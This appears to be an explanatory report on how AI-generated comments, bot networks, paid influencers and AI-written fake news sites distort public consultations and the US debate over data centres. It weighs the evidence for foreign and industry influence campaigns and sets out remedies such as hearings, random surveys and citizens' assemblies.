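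If agencies ask for names, commenters need to know beforehand who will see them, because someone who learns only afterwards that her name is on a public website can't undo the exposure. An earlier GAO review, described in the Benton Institute's *Selected Agencies Should Clearly Communicate Practices Associated with Identity Information*, called on agencies to explain this clearly.

Asking about funding is less of a burden. In the Scottish consultation, 11 respondents declared direct links to the tobacco industry and eight declared indirect ones, together 22% of the total. But the British health department summarised the views of people with such links and then gave those views no weight in its decision, because an international treaty obliges it to protect health policy from the industry. Anyone with a link therefore has a good reason not to declare it, so the question works best on people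 who are honest or who expect somebody to check.

### Ignoring the count

If officials looked only at the arguments, a campaign would gain nothing from sending the same letter 20,000 times. In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures, published advice that partly supports this approach. As GAO summarises it, agencies should consider posting one example of a set of identical comments, or reporting the total separately if they have the resources. They should use software to find duplicates and flag computer-generated comments. The Conference also suggested letting people ask agencies to remove or anonymise comments that others sent in their names. This protects people who find out, but few are likely to search a docket for their own names.

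The advice came before most people could use a chatbot, and the IRS's experience shows where it is out of date. The tax agency received 29,989 comments on a proposed tax credit for clean hydrogen, and its officials said that interest groups had given their members templates. Software can group copies of a template, but a chatbot writes a different comment for each person, even when they all make the same point. An earlier proposal on digital assets such as cryptocurrencies drew 44,821 comments, and some commenters said they had used AI. Others complained that the agency had been "spammed" and worried that nobody would notice their own concerns.

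One person working full-time at two minutes per comment would need about nine months to read all 44,821 comments. The IRS said it had enough staff at the time and that the comments hadn't substantially delayed the rule. It has software for finding duplicates but has used it on only about five proposals, partly because officials sometimes find it quicker to work by hand. Congress cancelled the digital assets rule in 2025, so the work of answering the comments had little lasting effect.

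The IRS has no way to identify comments written with AI, and its officials say they must consider every unique comment, whoever or whatever wrote it. The Conference's advice to flag computer-generated comments covers only those that software both writes and submits without a person's involvement. It doesn't apply to a taxpayer who asks a chatbot for a draft, checks it and submits it herself. But an official who sees only the text can't tell her comment from one that software wrote and sent by itself.

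GAO recommended that the IRS adopt a policy for mass comments, including AI-assisted ones. According to GAO's summary, the report's six recommendations also covered economic analysis and public hearings, and the Treasury disagreed with four of the six.

Agencies could use language models to group comments by argument instead of wording. GAO similarly used one to find the main themes in public suggestions for tax guidance. IRS lawyers said they would have to assess whether such analysis satisfied the law. The software might also file an unusual and useful comment under a common theme, for example by filing a plumber's explanation of a deadline under "concerns about cost". Officials can guard against this by reading the comments that fit their group least well, along with a random sample of the rest.

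The number of answers can also still matter after they are grouped. The British health department sorted individuals' written answers with software, and judged the strength of themes in organisations' answers by how often they came up. The consultation form had 27 text boxes of up to 300 words. If the bots had filled in one box each, they could have added 27 million words and made their operator's favourite argument look like the main public concern.

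Genuine participants also lose something when counts are ignored. Many people who send a template have no technical knowledge to add and can contribute only by adding to the number of objectors. The air district's board includes elected members, who can reasonably want to know how many residents oppose a charge on new heaters. An expert agency can more easily tell people that it wants evidence and not votes, and saying so on the form would be fairer than letting them believe that every letter counts.

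### Hearings and random samples

At a hearing, officials can ask commenters to explain their comments. GAO's auditors attended one in July 2025 on the taxation of cloud computing, where two members of the public spoke to five officials. The officials asked follow-up questions, and one official said an answer had been helpful. A speaker who has invented a business or copied an argument will have more trouble with such questions than with a comment form.

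Hearings favor people who are free during the day, including lobbyists, who are paid to attend. The IRS holds its hearings in Washington, and people elsewhere can take part only by telephone. GAO recommended better remote access, which would let more people speak but would also make it easier to join using an AI-generated voice. Agencies could use hearings to question people who have made important factual claims in writing, instead of relying on whoever attends.

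Officials who want to know how many people support a rule can get a better answer by surveying a random sample of the public. Sending invitations to randomly chosen postal addresses keeps someone who runs AI agents from volunteering thousands of them as respondents. A person who is invited could still let a chatbot fill in the survey, but that would affect only one response. People without internet access can take part if the survey offers a paper form or a telephone number.

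Such surveys are slower and more expensive than online panels, and most people ignore the invitation, so the pollster has to correct for differences between those who answer and those who don't. People also can't volunteer for them. A resident who feels strongly about gas heaters may never be invited, so an agency that uses a survey to measure opinion still needs an open consultation where she can give her reasons.

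## What has this done to the public debate about AI?

Americans who want to influence AI policy can write to legislators, comment on draft rules, speak at local hearings, answer polls and vote. Some of these are much harder to fake than others. Election offices check voters against a register and speakers at a county meeting have to turn up in person, but anyone can email or post under an invented name. Opponents of data centres, the large buildings full of computers where AI companies train and run their models, have used most of these channels. Some of the industry's supporters have replied that much of the opposition comes from China.

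### What OpenAI and X found

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), a threat report from June, describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned and believed came from China. One group, named "Data Center Bandwagon" by OpenAI, made comments and cartoons claiming that data centres were raising ordinary families' electricity bills. Its operators wrote their prompts in Chinese, posed as Americans and posted the results on X beside links to genuine news stories. OpenAI thinks they worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. The other group mostly attacked American tariffs and technology policy.

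OpenAI found no evidence that the data centre campaign had spread meaningfully beyond the campaign's own accounts. "The debate existed already," OpenAI's lead investigator, Ben Nimmo, told reporters, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026). OpenAI's judgement is easier to believe because the company depends on new data centres and would have gained more from announcing that the campaign had worked.

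In August, X said it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Of these, 200 (about 0.1%) had posted about American AI and energy policy, according to X's statement, quoted in Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*. X didn't say how many people had seen those posts or what the other accounts were doing.

Darren Linvill, who studies online propaganda at Clemson University, searched an archive of suspended accounts for an unusual hashtag in X's screenshots. The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that he found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts that had received no engagement. His search would have missed accounts that didn't use the hashtag, so there may have been more posts. He also recognised some of them from OpenAI's report,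 so the two announcements seem to describe at least partly the same campaign and shouldn't count as separate discoveries.

Outside researchers used to get better data. Renée DiResta helped analyse such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that has since closed. In 2022 Twitter gave her group and others the posts of six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the US midterm elections. DiResta writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that the networks produced 705,864 posts, of which 84% received no likes. A large number of accounts or posts is evidence of effort but doesn't show that anyone paid attention.

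### How many Americans object?

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area in March 2026, including 48% who strongly opposed it. Only 53% opposed a local nuclear plant. Opponents of data centers most often cited water and energy use, and majorities in both parties opposed local construction.

Other surveys found the same mood, although their questions differed. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) compares two surveys taken a few months apart. Masley's *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (2026) cites two polls of registered voters by the news site Heatmap. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* reports a YouGov result.

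| Survey | Date | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heatmap | August 2025 | Voters evenly split on a data centre nearby |
| Annenberg | February–March 2026 | 49% opposed one in their area |
| Gallup | March 2026 | 71% opposed one in their area |
| Heatmap | May 2026 | 71% opposed one nearby |
| Annenberg | June–July 2026 | 61% opposed one in their area |
| YouGov | August 2026 | 47% called new ones bad for the country, 24% good |

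Annenberg's figures are probably lower than Gallup's partly because Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed construction, and a quarter chose that answer in the summer.

Chinese propaganda is unlikely to have changed the opponents' minds, though a poll showing that they exist can't rule it out. The rise of 12 percentage points is equivalent to about 30 million adults, and it came months after the 90 posts that Linvill found.

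AI respondents can contaminate online polls, but opponents of data centres have also voted and protested in person, which software can't do. In Monterey Park, a Californian city of 62,000 people, 86% of voters approved a permanent ban on data centres, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*. Hundreds of people gathered in Box Elder County, Utah, to protest against Stratos, a data centre planned for 40,000 acres.

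### Real opponents called foreign

The accusations began before OpenAI published anything. In May 2026 Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and the lead investor in Stratos, said on Fox News that his staff had examined internet addresses and found "two cells" in Utah. He claimed that a nonprofit, Alliance for a Better Utah, and a political consultancy, Elevate Strategies, were working for the Chinese government, and he named several of their current and former employees.

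Both organisations denied it. Alliance for a Better Utah said O'Leary had claimed it was receiving millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, an NPR report, found from the group's tax documents that it took in about $200,000 in 2024, similar to other years. O'Leary later said he had "no evidence" for his statements and now faces a defamation suit over them, according to *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026).

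Politicians made similar claims. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the opposition was "not organic and local" and that some of it had foreign funding. In June a House committee asked the FBI and White House advisers to brief it on foreign influence. Semafor reports that a Republican lawmaker called for legal action against American nonprofits he accused of having Chinese backing.

X's announcement then gave people who believed this a large number to repeat. The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, ran it under the headline *X Smashes Massive Chinese Bot Army Targeting American Energy, AI Supremacy*. DiResta writes that politicians were already inflating 200 accounts to 200,000 and claiming that these had manufactured the opposition. Axios said in its headline that China was "secretly fueling" American rage, but in the article it called the domestic opposition "very real".

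Industry groups have also treated an account's location as evidence against what it posts. They gave Axios examples of foreign posts for *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim*, but admitted they couldn't say how many came from China or its proxies. One account in Africa described failing water pressure near a data centre in Georgia, a story that resembled New York Times reporting. A Facebook page called "Indiana Life", which has 44,000 followers and is run from Bangladesh, is more deceptive because its name suggests a local voice. But neither example shows that a government was involved, and the water problems in Georgia don't depend on who posts about them.

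### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage someone gains by dismissing something genuine as fake when people know that fakes exist. O'Leary could benefit from it without finding a fake protester, as long as his audience thought fake protesters were plausible.

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from calling true stories misinformation, using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. Politicians who falsely called the story misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or said nothing. They gained support by making people unsure what was true and by encouraging their supporters to rally against an opponent. The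 tactic worked against written reports but was largely ineffective against video.

These experiments were about politicians escaping blame, so they don't measure how many people believed the claims about Utah. Still, the difference between text and video suggests that an official can more easily persuade himself that 20,000 emails are fake than that a crowded meeting is fake, especially one he attended.

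This may be why the accusation achieved so little locally. After the president of the Utah Senate raised concerns, O'Leary agreed to shrink Stratos to a quarter of its original size. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, halted data centre construction and said he did so after listening to constituents and that China had nothing to do with it. The tactic may work better in Washington, where legislators are further from the sites and rely more on what others tell them about the opposition.

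### Why some people see a serious threat

Not everyone who worries about foreign influence thinks it created the opposition. OpenAI considers the campaign important because the operators were testing which messages might work. It cites a precedent from 2022, when a pro-China network used fake accounts to attack Lynas, an Australian company planning to process rare earths in Texas, and then two other mining firms. China dominates the market for rare earths, which are metals used in electronics.

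In work reports that they asked ChatGPT to edit, the operators also planned improvements: lasting Facebook accounts with believable daily lives, backup accounts in case the platform caught them, and paid advertising. If an operation fails, its operators can try again months later with different accounts, and each attempt costs little.

Alethea, a company that sells intelligence about online threats, found Russian, Chinese and Iranian media or accounts spreading criticism of American data centres. It warned that this could lead to stalled permits and "radicalized opposition". But it told Richards that it had not tried to measure impact, and he found that nearly all its examples repeated or repackaged the work of American journalists and researchers, often for readers outside the United States. In The Statesman's *How China-linked operators used ChatGPT to stir America’s tech debates* (2026),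 John Moolenaar, a Republican congressman, also cites articles in Chinese state media, but he adds that "some elements in China" use more disguised methods.

Payments to real people are harder to detect than bots. Linvill can't rule out that China is secretly paying influencers, though he thinks it has no need to. Masley thinks China's overall effect is negligible, but accepts that a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party funds a network of fringe groups in the United States. He says those groups, along with many angry locals, have helped block data centres in one or two places. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, which advocates for the cryptocurrency industry, published similar claims, but several of the groups it named denied having Chinese funding.

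National polls can't show whether this matters, because a few dozen people at a meeting may sway a council vote. There are also fewer independent researchers studying such operations. DiResta's group at Stanford published more than 70 analyses of them between 2019 and 2024, and much of the recent evidence comes from companies with a stake in data centres. There is little evidence of a successful Chinese campaign, but that would be more reassuring if X had let outsiders examine all 200,000 accounts.

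### The allegations about Leading the Future

American companies and donors also have reasons to hide their part in this debate. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on American elections. It supports rapid AI development and lighter regulation. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the PAC had $31.5 million left at the end of June, after giving $20 million to affiliated groups. Its sister organisation, Build American AI, is a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

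**Paid influencers.** In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that a marketing agency had invited her to join a campaign for Build American AI. The agency offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the danger of Chinese AI. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) reproduces parts of her article. Two influencers who write about family life had labelled their posts as advertisements without naming the advertiser, so their followers could tell that someone had paid, but not that the payer wanted to influence AI policy. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against large technology companies, but the central evidence is strong because Lorenz received the offer herself.

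**AI posing as reporters.** Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the pro-regulation AI advocacy group Encode, received an interview request from a "Michael Chen" at a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Chen offered only written questions. Johnston (2026), in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, found no reporter by that name connected with the site. Johnston also ran the site's 94 articles through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which labelled 69% fully AI-generated and 28% partly AI-generated.

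The site's code is better evidence than the detector. It contained a button for generating a story draft and fields for an "AI interviewer". The site's records showed that somebody typically published an article ten seconds after resolving the last problem the software had flagged. A Harvard professor had given Acutus his views, believing it was the work of independent journalists.

Johnston's evidence linking the site to the super PAC Leading the Future was indirect. The head of a public relations firm had shared the site's articles, and one of the firm's listed clients was a consultancy whose chief executive had co-founded Leading the Future. Futurism called this "not a smoking gun". According to Obsolete, a publication critical of the AI companies, Leading the Future then replied that a vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had ended the vendor's contract. The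 reply confirms a connection, but not who decided to use the site or who paid for the articles.

**Sock puppets.** Lorenz and Johnston later linked Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who worry about AI. The other, "John Doomer", pretended to be one of them and replied to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle. If the link is right, someone on the industry's side was making the industry's critics look violent.

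Others have repeated this allegation in stronger terms. The Tech Oversight Project says in its headline that Leading the Future funded the calls for violence, but its article links the accounts only to people connected with the group. Neither that article nor Obsolete's includes a reply from Leading the Future to this allegation.

OpenAI says it hasn't funded or otherwise supported either organisation, doesn't direct Leading the Future and can't see into its operations. It describes Brockman's donations as personal. Critics point out that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, helped to set up the super PAC, though he says he has no part in its daily decisions. Obsolete reports that the head of Build American AI called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a journalist, which OpenAI disputes.

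Some of the network's methods are ordinary but still misleading. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that Build American AI had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements to collect about 500,000 "grassroots" supporters, or roughly a dollar each. Many of these supporters are probably real people, but some of the advertisements asked them to support a national standard for AI that the organisation has never described in detail. The group didn't answer Transformer's questions.

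Campaign Legal Center filed a separate complaint with the Federal Election Commission accusing two of the network's other super PACs of using shell companies to hide their spending (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026).

Other campaigns have no known sponsor. *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* (Johnston, 2026) describes five conservative influencers who published seven similar attacks on a Florida data centre bill within 27 hours, just before a committee passed the bill 24–1. Johnston suspects a firm that pays for such posts, but says he has no proof of payment.

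### Hidden campaigns for stricter rules

The clearest examples on the other side are the Chinese accounts, which argued against data centres while hiding who they were. The evidence about American organisations is thinner. Public First Action, which opposes Leading the Future, presents itself as fighting "Big Tech", but Transformer points out that its only disclosed donor is Anthropic. The donation is public, but the slogan gives a misleading idea of who is paying.

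Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about the risks of advanced AI, was funding AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. The grants were public, but a company lobbying one of those offices might not have known about them. Johnston also mentions accusations that OpenAI had quietly organised a coalition for children's safety. If the accusations are true, the coalition was a hidden campaign for regulation, though on terms that OpenAI preferred.

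None of this is as well documented as the influencer payments or the AI reporter. That may reflect a real difference, but it also depends on who has investigated. Johnston runs a group that monitors AI companies, and he says an anonymous account with ties to the industry has attacked him. The industry's allies have mostly searched for foreign money. Few neutral people have investigated American groups that want stricter rules.

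### Choosing participants by lot

Governments could avoid some of these arguments by inviting people instead of waiting for them to volunteer. In a citizens' assembly, organisers invite people at random and choose a group from those who accept, so that its mix of ages, sexes and regions resembles the population's. The members hear from experts, discuss the subject and make recommendations. If they meet in person, staff can check each member against the invitation, and nobody has to judge whether their writing looks human.

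Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs used this approach in March 2024, when fraudsters were filling social media with advertisements that used celebrities' faces. The ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 of the people who volunteered. They met by video in groups of about ten to discuss online fraud and how platforms should protect the integrity of information.

In July 2024 Taiwan passed an anti-fraud law that requires large advertising platforms to verify their advertisers and show who paid for each advertisement. Platforms that break these rules may share liability for victims' losses. These measures were close to what the assembly's participants had supported. It is hard to say how much the assembly contributed, because the government already had strong reasons to act, but the assembly gave ministers evidence of public support that the platforms couldn't easily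 dismiss as the work of bots.

A lottery makes fake participants much less useful. Suppose a campaign controls 10,000 of 30 million mobile numbers. In an open consultation, it could send 10,000 comments. If the ministry instead texts 200,000 numbers at random, about 67 messages will reach the campaign. If the campaign volunteers in response to all of them, and only 1% of the other people texted volunteer, it will supply about 3% of the volunteers and can expect about 15 of the 450 places.

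The campaign would still get 15 places, more than it deserves, because so few honest people accept a place. It would also need 15 people, or convincing video fakes, to join the discussion. Confirming participants offline would remove the fakes but make the assembly more expensive and harder for people with jobs or children to attend.

As with random surveys, the people who accept an invitation may differ from those who don't. Organisers can balance the group by age or region, but not easily by interest in politics or trust in government. Organisers also choose the question and the experts, so a company that can't plant members may try to influence those choices instead.

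The organisers have to run the lottery honestly too. In 2018 Ireland's Citizens' Assembly removed seven replacement members after learning that a recruiter had found them through personal contacts instead of random visits to homes.

An assembly's members read the same news and social media as everyone else, so a campaign can still try to persuade them before they meet. Like a random survey, an assembly can't replace open hearings. An assembly of 100 people drawn from all of Utah would include only about two residents of Box Elder County, where O'Leary plans to build Stratos.
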